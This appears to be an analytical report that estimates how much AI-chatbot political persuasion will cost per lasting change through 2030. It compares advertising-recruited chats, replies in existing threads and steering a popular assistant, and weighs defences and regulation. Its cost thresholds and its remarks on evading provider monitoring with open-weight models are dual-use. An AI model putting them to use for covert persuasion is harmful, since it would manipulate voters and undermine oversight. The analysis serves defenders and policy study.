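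Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing did. Falling AI prices save a campaign that has to recruit strangers less than five cents per conversation.

The cost in 2030 will depend much more on how the operator gets people talking. It can advertise for people to talk to, as the Yale team did, or have its accounts join existing conversations. It might also control, or be able to steer, a chatbot that people already use. The projections for these three cases are original calculations, not published forecasts, and extend late-2026 costs along assumed trends.

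### A trend for each term

The inference projection starts from the ten-exchange conversation on GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs 10.3 cents at list prices, and applies three rates of decline. The slowest, 3.4-fold a year, comes from the quality-adjusted index of Zhang and colleagues. The middle rate, 10-fold a year, is the top of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found. The fastest, 13-fold a year, comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which reports a fall of 47% a quarter since 2023.

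Researchers also disagree about the causes of these declines. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that estimates of how fast AI is becoming more efficient differ by about a factor of ten. The difference matters a great deal for Tadepalli's question of whether AI research could speed itself up, but hardly at all to a propagandist, because even at the slowest rate the conversation would cost less than a tenth of a cent by late 2030.

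These rates apply to an operator that keeps buying the same quality of model. Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically stop serving a version of a closed model after 16 months, so an operator using closed models would have to switch about three times by 2030 and check each time that the new model was still persuasive. If it always bought the best model available, its inference costs might not fall at all.

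Advertising prices have no comparable trend. According to Meta's annual results, its average price per advertisement fell 16% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, then rose 10% in 2024. The middle projection starts at $3.63, which the Yale team paid for advertising per conversation, and rises 5% a year. The high projection starts at $4.90, the top of that test's margin of error, and rises 20% a year. Costs would rise that fast if, each year, advertisements became 10% more expensive and the share of viewers who respond fell by about 8%. The low projection starts at $1.76, the estimated cost per reply in one midterm texting campaign, and falls 10% a year as people get used to talking to machines.

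Projecting account prices is mostly guesswork because the Cambridge index is too new to show a trend. A new law could affect prices more than any trend. An Australian account already costs about 32 times as much as a British one, partly because of identification rules.

Some legal campaigns already seem to be dropping human review of each message. Tom Carroll, the chief executive of the texting firm Convos, says in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) that its bots answer within 30 seconds. At the pace assumed earlier, a reviewer would need 40 seconds to check one draft, so probably no one approves each reply. Software agents could take over more of this work. Tadepalli cites a finding by the evaluator METR that the length of software and research tasks leading models can complete has doubled every four to seven months. METR's newer estimate,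 from November 2026, is a doubling time of 3.6 months.

Those tasks differ a lot from spotting a remark that reveals a false persona, and some firms still want people involved. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win provides texting for progressive groups, warned in the same article that people can get a chatbot to say horrific things in a candidate's voice. In the middle projection, a worker reads every transcript in 2026, one in four in 2028 and one in twenty in 2030.

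Newer models have been more persuasive in tests by Chen and colleagues, and the trend may continue. But persuasion training has made the leading closed models only slightly more persuasive, so they may have less room to improve. In the low projection, the immediate effect rises from 20 percentage points to 26, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has already reached when arguing for liberal positions.

The middle projection assumes that the effects of better arguments and warier listeners cancel out. In the high projection, the field discount starts at 14%, which is the median expert's estimate for video, and halves by 2030.

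| Input | Low cost | Middle | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up, per engaged person | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Recruitment by advertising | $1.76, falling 10% a year | $3.63, rising 5% a year | $4.90, rising 20% a year |
| Accounts, per engaged person | $0.02, no change | $0.38, rising 10% a year | $1.02, rising 30% a year |
| Annual fall in inference prices | 13-fold | 10-fold | 3.4-fold |
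| Supervision, per conversation | None | 20 cents in 2026, 5 in 2028, 1 in 2030 | 90 cents |
| Lasting changes per 100 engaged people | 8.6, rising to 11.2 | 3.4 | 0.49, falling to 0.25 |

The advertising case includes every row except accounts, and the second case includes every row except recruitment. A chatbot that people already use has different costs, discussed later.

### The projected costs

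All the figures in this table are original calculations of the cost per lasting change.

| How the operator reaches people | Projection | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Low | $27 | $19 | $15 |
| | Middle | $131 | $135 | $146 |
| | High | $1,310 | $2,420 | $4,720 |
| Conversations already under way | Low | $8 | $5 | $5 |
| | Middle | $39 | $30 | $32 |
| | High | $670 | $910 | $1,760 |
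| A chatbot people already use | Low | $0.80 | Under $0.01 | Under $0.01 |
| | Middle | $48 | $44 | $44 |
| | High | $1,160 | $1,140 | $1,140 |

The low rows assume that every input turns out favorably for the operator, and the high rows assume that every input turns out unfavorably. Neither case is likely, so the true range is probably narrower. The middle rows aren't predictions either, because several inputs are guesses.

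### Recruiting people by advertising

In the middle projection, persuasion gets more expensive even though inference becomes almost free. Recruitment accounts for 82% of the cost per engaged person in 2026 and 90% in 2030. Inference accounts for about 2% in 2026 and drops below 1% during 2027, whichever rate of price decline applies. An operator still paying 41 cents a conversation for a frontier model in 2030 would add only $12 to the cost of a lasting change.

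Very long conversations are a partial exception. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told Javaid that some people talk to the firm's chatbot for hours. A hundred exchanges on Sol, with the full history sent each time, cost about $4.70 at 2026 prices. If one engaged person in a hundred talked for that long, the average cost of inference would rise by about five cents, or roughly 50%.

The low projection falls from $27 to $15, mainly because recruitment gets cheaper and the model persuades more people. Free inference accounts for only about a dollar of the difference.

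### Joining conversations already under way

Inference matters more when accounts reply to strangers who are already arguing, because the model also has to write to people who never answer. An opening reply costs about 0.75 cents on Sol, assuming 1,500 tokens of instructions, 500 tokens of earlier discussion and a 350-token reply. The middle projection assumes that one person in twenty answers. The operator then spends 15 cents on opening replies for each engaged person, which is more than the conversation itself costs. (The low projection assumes one in five and the high projection one in a hundred.)

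Inference therefore makes up 19% of the middle cost in 2026. The cost of a lasting change falls from $39 to $30 by 2028, mainly because inference gets cheaper. After that, further price declines save almost nothing, since inference drops below 1% of the total in the spring of 2028 if prices fall 10-fold a year, and in mid-2029 if they fall 3.4-fold. Set-up and accounts then make up nearly all of the cost, and more expensive accounts push it back up to $32.

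This looks like the cheapest option for an operator without a chatbot of its own, but the calculation assumes that a reply in a public thread persuades as well as a private conversation. It may persuade less, because the person is defending a position in front of others. The calculation also leaves out any bystanders who change their minds, which would lower the cost per person. The supply of people who want to argue with strangers is limited, so the price would probably rise quickly for an operator who needed hundreds of thousands of them.

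### Steering a chatbot people already use

The potential audience for the third method is large. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, and 42% of those users searched for information with them. That is about one adult in five, or some 55 million people. Some voters have asked AI to research their ballots and even to choose a candidate, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026).

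A chatbot can influence such people without anyone trying to steer it. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* quotes Matt Lusty, a campaign consultant who asked ChatGPT in 2024 whom he should vote for as a "MAGA Republican". ChatGPT recommended a candidate because of a Donald Trump endorsement the candidate didn't have.

An operator who already controls the assistant would pay very little for the text used to try to influence a person. Suppose the person sends 40 messages a week for eight weeks, and each one carries 500 extra tokens of instructions. With caching, those instructions and a few short remarks about the chosen issue would cost about 1.8 cents on Sol.

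The middle projection uses the 1-point effect from the eight-week trial and assumes that 45% of it lasts. It also assumes that one user in a hundred notices the bias and leaves, and that each user is worth $20 a year, a figure invented for this projection. Losing those customers costs 20 cents per user, or 11 times as much as the inference. Without that loss, a lasting change would cost about $4 in 2026 and 4 cents in 2028. A government that didn't care about the company's revenue could persuade people far more cheaply than a business could.

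By late 2028, inference makes up less than 1% of the cost in the middle projection. In the low projection, where no users leave, inference is the entire cost, but by 2028 it is less than a cent per lasting change.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The low cost projection assumes an effect of 3.7 points, the top of the trial's range. The high cost projection assumes a quarter of a point and that one user in twenty leaves. The trial's range also includes zero, in which case no amount of spending would produce a lasting change.

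A different calculation suggests that the middle value is at least plausible. If one user in ten asked about an issue and got a one-sided answer as effective as the conversations in the middle projection, the operator would change 0.34 minds per hundred users, compared with 0.45 based on the trial.

These costs apply only to an operator that already has the users. One that had to spend $5 per user to buy or build the service would pay about $1,160 per lasting change, far more than advertising would cost.

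### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the middle projection for advertising in 2030, $146, and changes one input at a time. These are also original calculations.

| Input | Values tried | Cost per lasting change in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Field discount | 72% to 7% | $101 to $1,040 |
| Recruitment cost | $1.15 to $10.16 | $49 to $316 |
| Immediate effect | 26 to 10 percentage points | $84 to $219 |
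| Share that lasts some weeks | 60% to 35% | $109 to $188 |
| Supervision | None to every reply | $146 to $172 |
| Annual fall in inference prices | 13-fold to 3.4-fold | $146 either way |

The field discount and the recruitment cost affect the result most, followed by the immediate effect. Switching from the fastest to the slowest decline in inference prices changes the result by two cents.

For accounts that join existing conversations, the field discount again has the largest effect on the projected cost, which ranges from $22 to $226 in 2030 depending on the discount. Account costs have the next largest effect, with a range of $16 to $101. For a chatbot that people already use, the cost depends almost entirely on how far it can shift opinion and how many users it loses by trying.

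### Forces that could push costs up

People could become less responsive as more campaigns compete for their attention. Carroll told Javaid that Convos worked with 10 campaigns in its first year, hoped to work with more than 100 in 2026, and had signed roughly half that number by July. Older methods have already become less effective. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, said that campaigns turned to texting as landlines disappeared and people grew suspicious of strangers at the door. If competition halved the share of people who respond to advertisements, recruitment costs would double and the middle projection for 2030 would rise from $146 to $277.

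Opposing messages could also cancel each other out. If a rival won back a share q of the people a campaign had persuaded, the cost per lasting change would rise from K to K/(1 − q), so losing half of them would double it. This may be a small problem if two chatbots each engage 1% of the public, because only one in a hundred of the first chatbot's contacts would also talk to the second if the two groups were unrelated. The overlap would be larger in practice, because people who answer one unknown sender are probably more likely to answer another. Opposing messages can also reach them through television advertisements and friends.

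Some audiences are harder to persuade. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the 2025 experiments, notes that chatbots promoting a national candidate persuaded only people who had initially opposed that candidate. A campaign whose advertisements mostly attracted its own supporters would therefore change fewer minds per conversation than these projections assume.

Growing distrust is harder to forecast. The Wisconsin group's text message introduced its sender as a virtual assistant, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. Its reply rate was about the same as Vector Political's, so telling people about the AI doesn't seem to have driven many away. But the two campaigns differed in too many ways for a firm comparison. A chatbot seller quoted in Campaigns and Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* said that some people are reluctant to talk to an AI,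 while others have longer conversations once they know it is one. He called this evidence anecdotal.

Politicians seem less confident. Santalucia told Javaid it was "very muddy" how the public would come to see the tool, which is one reason clients prefer not to talk about using it.

Even the price of inference could rise for a time. In a newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing power could become ten or more times as expensive once AI can do more of what top human workers do. At 2026 prices, a tenfold rise would add about $27 to the cost of a lasting change through advertising. By 2028, after prices had fallen tenfold each year for two years, the same rise would add about 27 cents.

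### Published forecasts and their record

Most published forecasts are about how persuasive AI will become and whether campaigns will use it, not what persuasion will cost. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* gave a 15% chance that OpenAI would rate one of its models "High" or above for persuasion risk, before any safeguards, by the end of 2025. OpenAI didn't, but it had dropped persuasion from the risks it formally tracked in April of that year, so the result is weak evidence of what its models could do. The company's earlier ratings weren't a good measure either because, as Chen and colleagues note, they relied largely on how persuasive people thought a message was.

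Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in October 2023 that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. The commentary on the 2025 experiments described AI as "a very good, but likely not superhuman, persuader" on the average political issue. Results from the 2026 contest against elite debaters now favour Altman's prediction, at least for typed conversations with paid participants.

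Schneier on Security's *AI and Voter Engagement* forecast that AI would "surely play a tactical role" in the 2026 midterms. The texting campaigns that CBS News described show that it did. The prediction was fairly safe because it concerned whether AI would be used, not whether chatbots would win votes.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues made the bolder forecast that chatbots would very likely become more persuasive as users came to trust them and form one-sided relationships with them, though they warned that long-term contact would be expensive. Newer models have become more persuasive, but in single conversations with strangers. The eight-week trial found no sign that persuasion increases with familiarity, although it tested brief remarks rather than open argument.

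## Cost levels at which defenders would have to change approach

A defence usually becomes more or less useful when one cost drops below another, for instance when an operator starts paying more for accounts than for the conversations held through them. Defenders therefore can't work out what to do from a forecast of how persuasive chatbots will become. The five comparisons below are based on the costs set out so far, and no company or government has adopted them. The fourth assumes that a small group has a budget of $1 million.

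| Comparison | Position in late 2026 | Gains value | Loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's reply costs less than a worker's | Crossed | Monitoring by model providers, if the operator has no open-weight alternative | Looking for language mistakes and pasted text |
| A conversation costs less than the account that carries it | Crossed with cheap models, if each account engages few people | Account checks and fast removal | Restricting access to models |
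| A lasting change costs less than through advertising | Not shown | Disclosure and campaign-spending rules | Treating automated political messages as suspicious |
| A month of contact with a million people costs under $1 million | Crossed for the conversations, but not if advertising has to find the people | Limits on messages to strangers | Sanctions and indictments aimed at governments |
| Approaching a person costs less than reviewing or answering the approach | Crossed for human reviewers | Automated screening | Human review of every case |

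### Replies that cost less than a worker's

A reply on GPT-6 Luna costs about a twentieth of a cent, while a troll-farm comment costs 22 cents at the pay rate that Timm and colleagues cite. Even if a worker approves every reply, at nine cents each, the model is cheaper, except when compared with a worker who handles dozens of chats at once, as some scam workers do. The best evidence that operators are acting on the difference would be payroll records showing that an operation had dismissed most of its writers while holding as many conversations as before. No public case documents that yet.

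Copied and pasted text has often exposed influence operations, as Goldstein and colleagues noted, but investigators are losing this clue because a model can word every message differently.

Provider monitoring should matter more once human writers are no longer a sensible fallback. But Musser found that, for posts, monitoring can never cost an operator more than switching to an open-weight model would, and the same limit holds for conversations. If the open model changed 10% fewer minds, monitoring could raise the hypothetical campaign's cost per lasting change from $110 to at most $122, however strict it was.

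Refusals by closed models are also an unreliable barrier. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus nearly always tried to persuade people on controversial and conspiratorial topics. GPT and Claude models have since improved, but Gemini has become worse.

Little is public about what monitoring costs a provider. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors. That system checks for dangerous behaviour by models during research, not for propaganda by customers. If screening customers' conversations added the same share, ten exchanges on GPT-6.2 Sol would cost about two cents more. Screening would also reduce users' privacy, because a provider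 can't look for covert political persuasion without scanning what everyone says about politics.

Monitoring is still worth having for what it reveals. OpenAI found Dark Clark and the Burke Institute's operators because they used ChatGPT.

### Conversations that cost less than the account

Suppose an account costs A dollars and a conversation costs M dollars. If the account engages k people before the platform removes it, the account cost per conversation is A/k, so accounts are the larger expense whenever k is less than A/M. On Luna, that threshold is about 20 people per account for an X account at the average price and about 200 for a WhatsApp account. On Sol, it is one person for X and ten for WhatsApp.

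Whether operators have crossed this threshold therefore depends on how many people a fake account engages before the platform removes it. Platforms could measure that but rarely publish anything like it. Once operators have crossed the threshold, platforms can hurt a campaign more by removing accounts faster than model providers can by raising prices.

In theory, raising the price of accounts also works as a defense. In the invented campaign, each extra dollar spent on accounts per engaged person adds $40 to the cost per lasting change. If each account engages one person, that cost is $106 at Britain's average account price and $232 at Australia's.

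Photo identification accounts for part of that price gap, but South Korea's experience suggests that such rules can harm ordinary users. From 2007, the country required large websites to check users' identities before they could post. A government study found that the share of malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13.0%. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from two popular sites, and the Constitutional Court struck the rule down a year later. Identity checks might affect influence operations differently from malicious comments, but any database of identities would still attract thieves.

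*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) lists further problems with proving that a person is behind an account. Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may need anonymity to speak safely. The paper still counts stronger proof of origin among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, and suggests letting verified people post anonymously.

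*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how that could work. An issuer checks that someone is a real person and gives them one digital credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing who they are. They appear under a different pseudonym on each site, so the sites can't compare records. The issuer still has to check that nobody enrols twice, usually with documents or biometrics. In March 2024, Spain's data-protection authority ordered Worldcoin, as the project was then called, to stop scanning irises in the country.

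People can also rent out their credentials. If they would do so for $5, an operator would pay about $5 per account, roughly the current price in Japan.

Schroeder and colleagues also suggest symbolic subscription fees. In October 2023, X began testing a fee of $1 a year for new accounts in New Zealand and the Philippines. A $1 fee would multiply the average cost of a verified X account by eleven. But if a platform charged all of its 500 million users, they would pay $500 million to make a campaign with 100,000 accounts pay an extra $100,000. Charging only new accounts, as X did, is much less wasteful.

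### Lasting changes that cost less than advertising

Once chatbots change minds more cheaply than advertising, ordinary campaigns have a reason to move their budgets to chatbots. By Chen and colleagues' estimates, chatbots would already be cheaper, but only because the researchers assumed that a chatbot keeps all of its effect outside a survey and that a video loses almost all of its effect.

A field experiment could settle the question by randomly inviting some voters to talk to a chatbot and showing others an advertisement, then surveying everyone weeks later, including people who ignored the invitation. The texting campaigns of 2026 are weaker evidence because political campaigns often buy tools before anyone knows whether they work.

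Detecting AI-written messages would do little to identify covert operators if lawful use became widespread. If 990 of every 1,000 automated political accounts belonged to open campaigns, only 1% of the accounts flagged by even a perfect detector would belong to covert operators. Investigators would have to look for false identities and hidden money instead.

Disclosure rules are more useful for acting against covert chatbots than for reducing persuasion. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels made no significant difference to how far the arguments moved them. Chen and colleagues found the same for conversations. Covert operators will ignore a disclosure rule, but if honest campaigns label their chatbots,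 an unlabelled one breaks the rule whatever it argues, and nobody has to judge whether its message is true. An honest campaign only has to add a sentence, though it may lose some replies, and ordinary users don't have to do anything.

### A month with a million people

On Luna, with no supervision and 30% of people leaving each week, a month of conversation costs about $110,000 if a million people start. To still have a million people on day 30, a campaign would have to start with 4.2 million, and the conversations would cost $460,000, which a small group could also afford.

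At the Yale team's advertising cost of $3.63 per starter, recruiting a million starters would cost $3.6 million, and recruiting enough people for a million to finish would cost $15 million. The size of the population would limit recruitment by texting strangers, because at a 1% reply rate the group would have to text more than 400 million people to have a million still taking part at the end of the month.

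Joining conversations already under way could bring the total under $1 million. A million starters would cost about $690,000, including $50,000 for set-up, under the middle assumptions used earlier for accounts and opening replies. This assumes the group can find 20 million people already arguing about the right subject, and few countries would have that many. No experiment has shown that a month of contact persuades people better than a single conversation.

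If an exposed operation had only a handful of staff but had kept up thousands of conversations for weeks, that would be good evidence that a small group had used conversational AI to try to influence people one by one on a large scale. The sanctions and indictments that governments use against other states would then be less effective, since a small group may have no officials to name and no assets abroad.

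Limits on unanswered messages would be more useful, because a campaign that gets one reply per hundred approaches sends far more unanswered messages than almost anyone else. In October 2025, WhatsApp said it would test a monthly cap on messages that people and businesses send without getting a response. If the cap were 30, each account lasted a month and 1% of strangers replied, the operator would need more than three accounts for each engaged person. At the average price of a WhatsApp account, the cost per lasting change would rise from $143 to $238. Most people would never notice such a cap, though community organisers and small businesses might.

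### Approaches that cost less than checking them

An opening reply on Luna costs about 0.04 cents, and a text message costs about 3 cents. A moderator paid $15 an hour who spends 40 seconds on a case costs about 17 cents per case. Defenders who rely on people to read everything therefore already spend more to review a message than it costs to send. A growing queue of unread reports, or a platform that stops answering them, would be a sign that human review isn't keeping up.

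Automated review is much cheaper. A model that reads a finished ten-exchange conversation once processes about 5,100 tokens, including 1,000 of instructions, which costs about 0.05 cents on Luna. Producing the conversation costs ten times as much.

Defenders have to screen many innocent conversations to find each covert one. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 belongs to a covert campaign, and the screening model catches it but wrongly flags 1% of the others. For each covert conversation found, the defender pays 51 cents to screen 1,000 conversations and $1.83 for a person to check 11 flags. The total, $2.34, is slightly less than the invented campaign spends on each engaged person. If only one conversation in 100,000 were covert, finding it would cost about $218, and the model would wrongly flag about 1,000 innocent conversations.

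End-to-end encryption also prevents platforms such as WhatsApp from reading messages, so defenders there have to rely on user reports and on patterns in who contacts whom, unless they weaken encryption for everyone.

### Answering with a chatbot

Defenders can also use AI to talk with people one by one, at the same falling prices. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect hadn't measurably faded two months later. Just over a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims made by the model as true and one as misleading.

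Subtracting the few people in the control group who changed their minds leaves about 25 lasting corrections per hundred conversations. At $3.68 a conversation, each correction would cost about $15, or $29 if half the effect survived outside the study. The middle estimate for a campaign that recruits through advertising is $131 per lasting change.

The comparison favors the defender, because the researchers paid believers to take part. The hypothetical campaign approaches about 10 million people and lastingly changes the views of 2,500 of them. A defender who doesn't know who they are would need about 4,000 conversations to reach one of them by chance, at a cost of $14,700. Some of the other 3,999 people might hold the same false belief for other reasons and benefit from the conversation. Putting corrections in assistants that people already use would avoid most of the recruitment cost.

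Models aren't automatically more persuasive when they argue for the truth. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version had nearly the same effect. A corrective conversation afterwards reversed the new beliefs. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting a conspiracy theory.

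Corrections are also only possible when a claim is false. If a chatbot uses true facts to turn someone against a minimum wage rise, that person has formed an opinion, not made an error, and a government that used its own chatbot to change the opinion back would itself be running an influence campaign. For this reason, Schroeder and colleagues call defensive chatbots perhaps the most perilous countermeasure. They would allow such chatbots only where someone has verified that manipulation is taking place, and only with clear labels, independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation.

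### The thresholds that companies use

Holden Karnofsky came closest to proposing a cost threshold in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment. A tripwire is a capability that a developer agrees not to reach without certain protections in place. One candidate is the ability to dramatically increase the number of people professional persuaders can get to change their views per dollar.

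If "dramatically" meant a tenfold drop, and professionals now pay $100 per lasting change, the threshold would be $10. With audiences recruited through advertising, the cost doesn't fall that far by 2030 even in the low-cost projection, which ends at $15. For an operator that controls a popular assistant, the cost could already be well below $10 under the most favourable assumptions, though the middle estimate is $48. A test of this tripwire would therefore have to specify the source of the audience as well as the model.

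OpenAI once had a threshold for persuasion risk. An early version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, graded persuasion from low to critical, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The company had said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the list of risks the company tracks under the framework. A risk now qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Gradual changes in opinion would most obviously fail the last test. OpenAI instead handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

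That was still the case in autumn 2026. When OpenAI classified its Astra model as a critical cybersecurity risk in September, its *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 framework as the one in force. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework, but its plans dealt with monitoring, alignment and security, and didn't mention persuasion.

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still includes it, marked "exploratory". A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm can reasonably be expected to result. Google recommends only moderate security for the files of such a model, because the harm would develop slowly and society has other ways to defend itself. OpenAI's requirement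 that harm be instantaneous or irremediable rests on similar reasoning, but Google tracks the risk and OpenAI does not.

The definition leaves out cost. A model that shifts opinions by a few points for a fraction of a cent might never "substantially" change anyone's mind, but it could matter more in an election than a much more persuasive model that costs $50 a conversation.

Google tests for the risk of manipulation with human participants. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told models to manipulate people about investments and dietary supplements, among other things. Manipulation worked least well on health, and success in one area didn't predict success in another, so a reassuring result on investments is little evidence of safety on elections. King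 also warns that laboratory behaviour doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 14 pages to manipulation, including tests by outsiders. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses manipulation, as one of three dangerous capabilities. Each developer decides whether its own model has crossed the risk threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

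### What European law covers

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, when this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A chatbot that poses as a neighbour and lies about an election might fall under the ban, although it would be hard to prove significant harm from one changed vote. The ban almost certainly wouldn't cover a labelled chatbot that makes accurate arguments.

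The same law requires developers to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. It also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the duties that come with that label.

Harmful manipulation is also one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. OpenAI signed the code, so it has agreed to assess in Europe a risk that its own framework no longer tracks.

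A separate regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Each advertisement must carry a label naming its sponsor, and the public must be able to find out what it cost. Advertisers may target people online only with data those people provided and agreed to have used for this purpose. Sponsors from outside the EU may not advertise in the three months before a vote. The regulation covers political messages spread "by any means", which plausibly includes a paid chatbot.

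Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Campaigns there can no longer buy the video advertisements that make chatbots look expensive by comparison, so they have more reason to try other methods. They also can't recruit people for a political chatbot through Meta, as the Yale team did. The rule was meant to make persuasion more visible, but it could push some of it into private messages, where outsiders see less.

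### Acting early or waiting for evidence

In a 2026 *Science* paper, Schroeder and 21 co-authors, including Pennycook and Rand, who worked on the corrective dialogues, make the best-known case for acting before crossing any of these thresholds causes visible damage. They warn of "swarms", groups of AI agents that have lasting identities, coordinate while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses and need little human supervision. Swarms could infiltrate communities and make an opinion look far more popular than it is.

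The paper argues for making attacks more expensive and more likely to be discovered, but doesn't promise to stop them. It recommends constant monitoring for coordinated behaviour, standard persuasion tests for new models, and an international observatory that would publish evidence of operations. According to the paper, platforms are unlikely to act voluntarily because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. It also concedes that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively.

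Other researchers had already argued that such fears were exaggerated. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that people already have access to more false content than they want, so more or better false content would change little. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in about half, and judged that the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI.

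Both arguments predate the largest persuasion experiments, which have weakened the claim that better content makes little difference. The objection about attention has held up well. Schroeder and colleagues cite the study that found no detectable effect on opinions from Russian posts on Twitter in 2016, and take it as a sign of the limits of human labour, which AI would remove. The finding fits the sceptics' view at least as well, since faster writing wouldn't have put the posts in front of the many users who saw few or none of them.

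Swarms might get around the problem by influencing bystanders, who are not counted in the cost formula. If each exchange also reached ten onlookers and influenced each of them a tenth as much as the person engaged, the cost per lasting change would halve. Nobody has measured such an effect for AI accounts in real communities, and there is no sign of one in the exposed operations.

Defences can also do harm. Hoes and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media-literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people less inclined to believe false claims, but also true ones. Prominent warnings about AI swarms could have the same effect. Schroeder and colleagues accept that some operators may want to be exposed because exposure spreads distrust.

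The sceptics' case is strongest against identity checks, because they burden every user and a leak can't be undone. It is much weaker against persuasion tests, disclosure rules, caps on unanswered messages and sharing data with researchers. These cost little compared with what campaigns already spend on recruitment, and a government or platform can drop them if the threat never appears.
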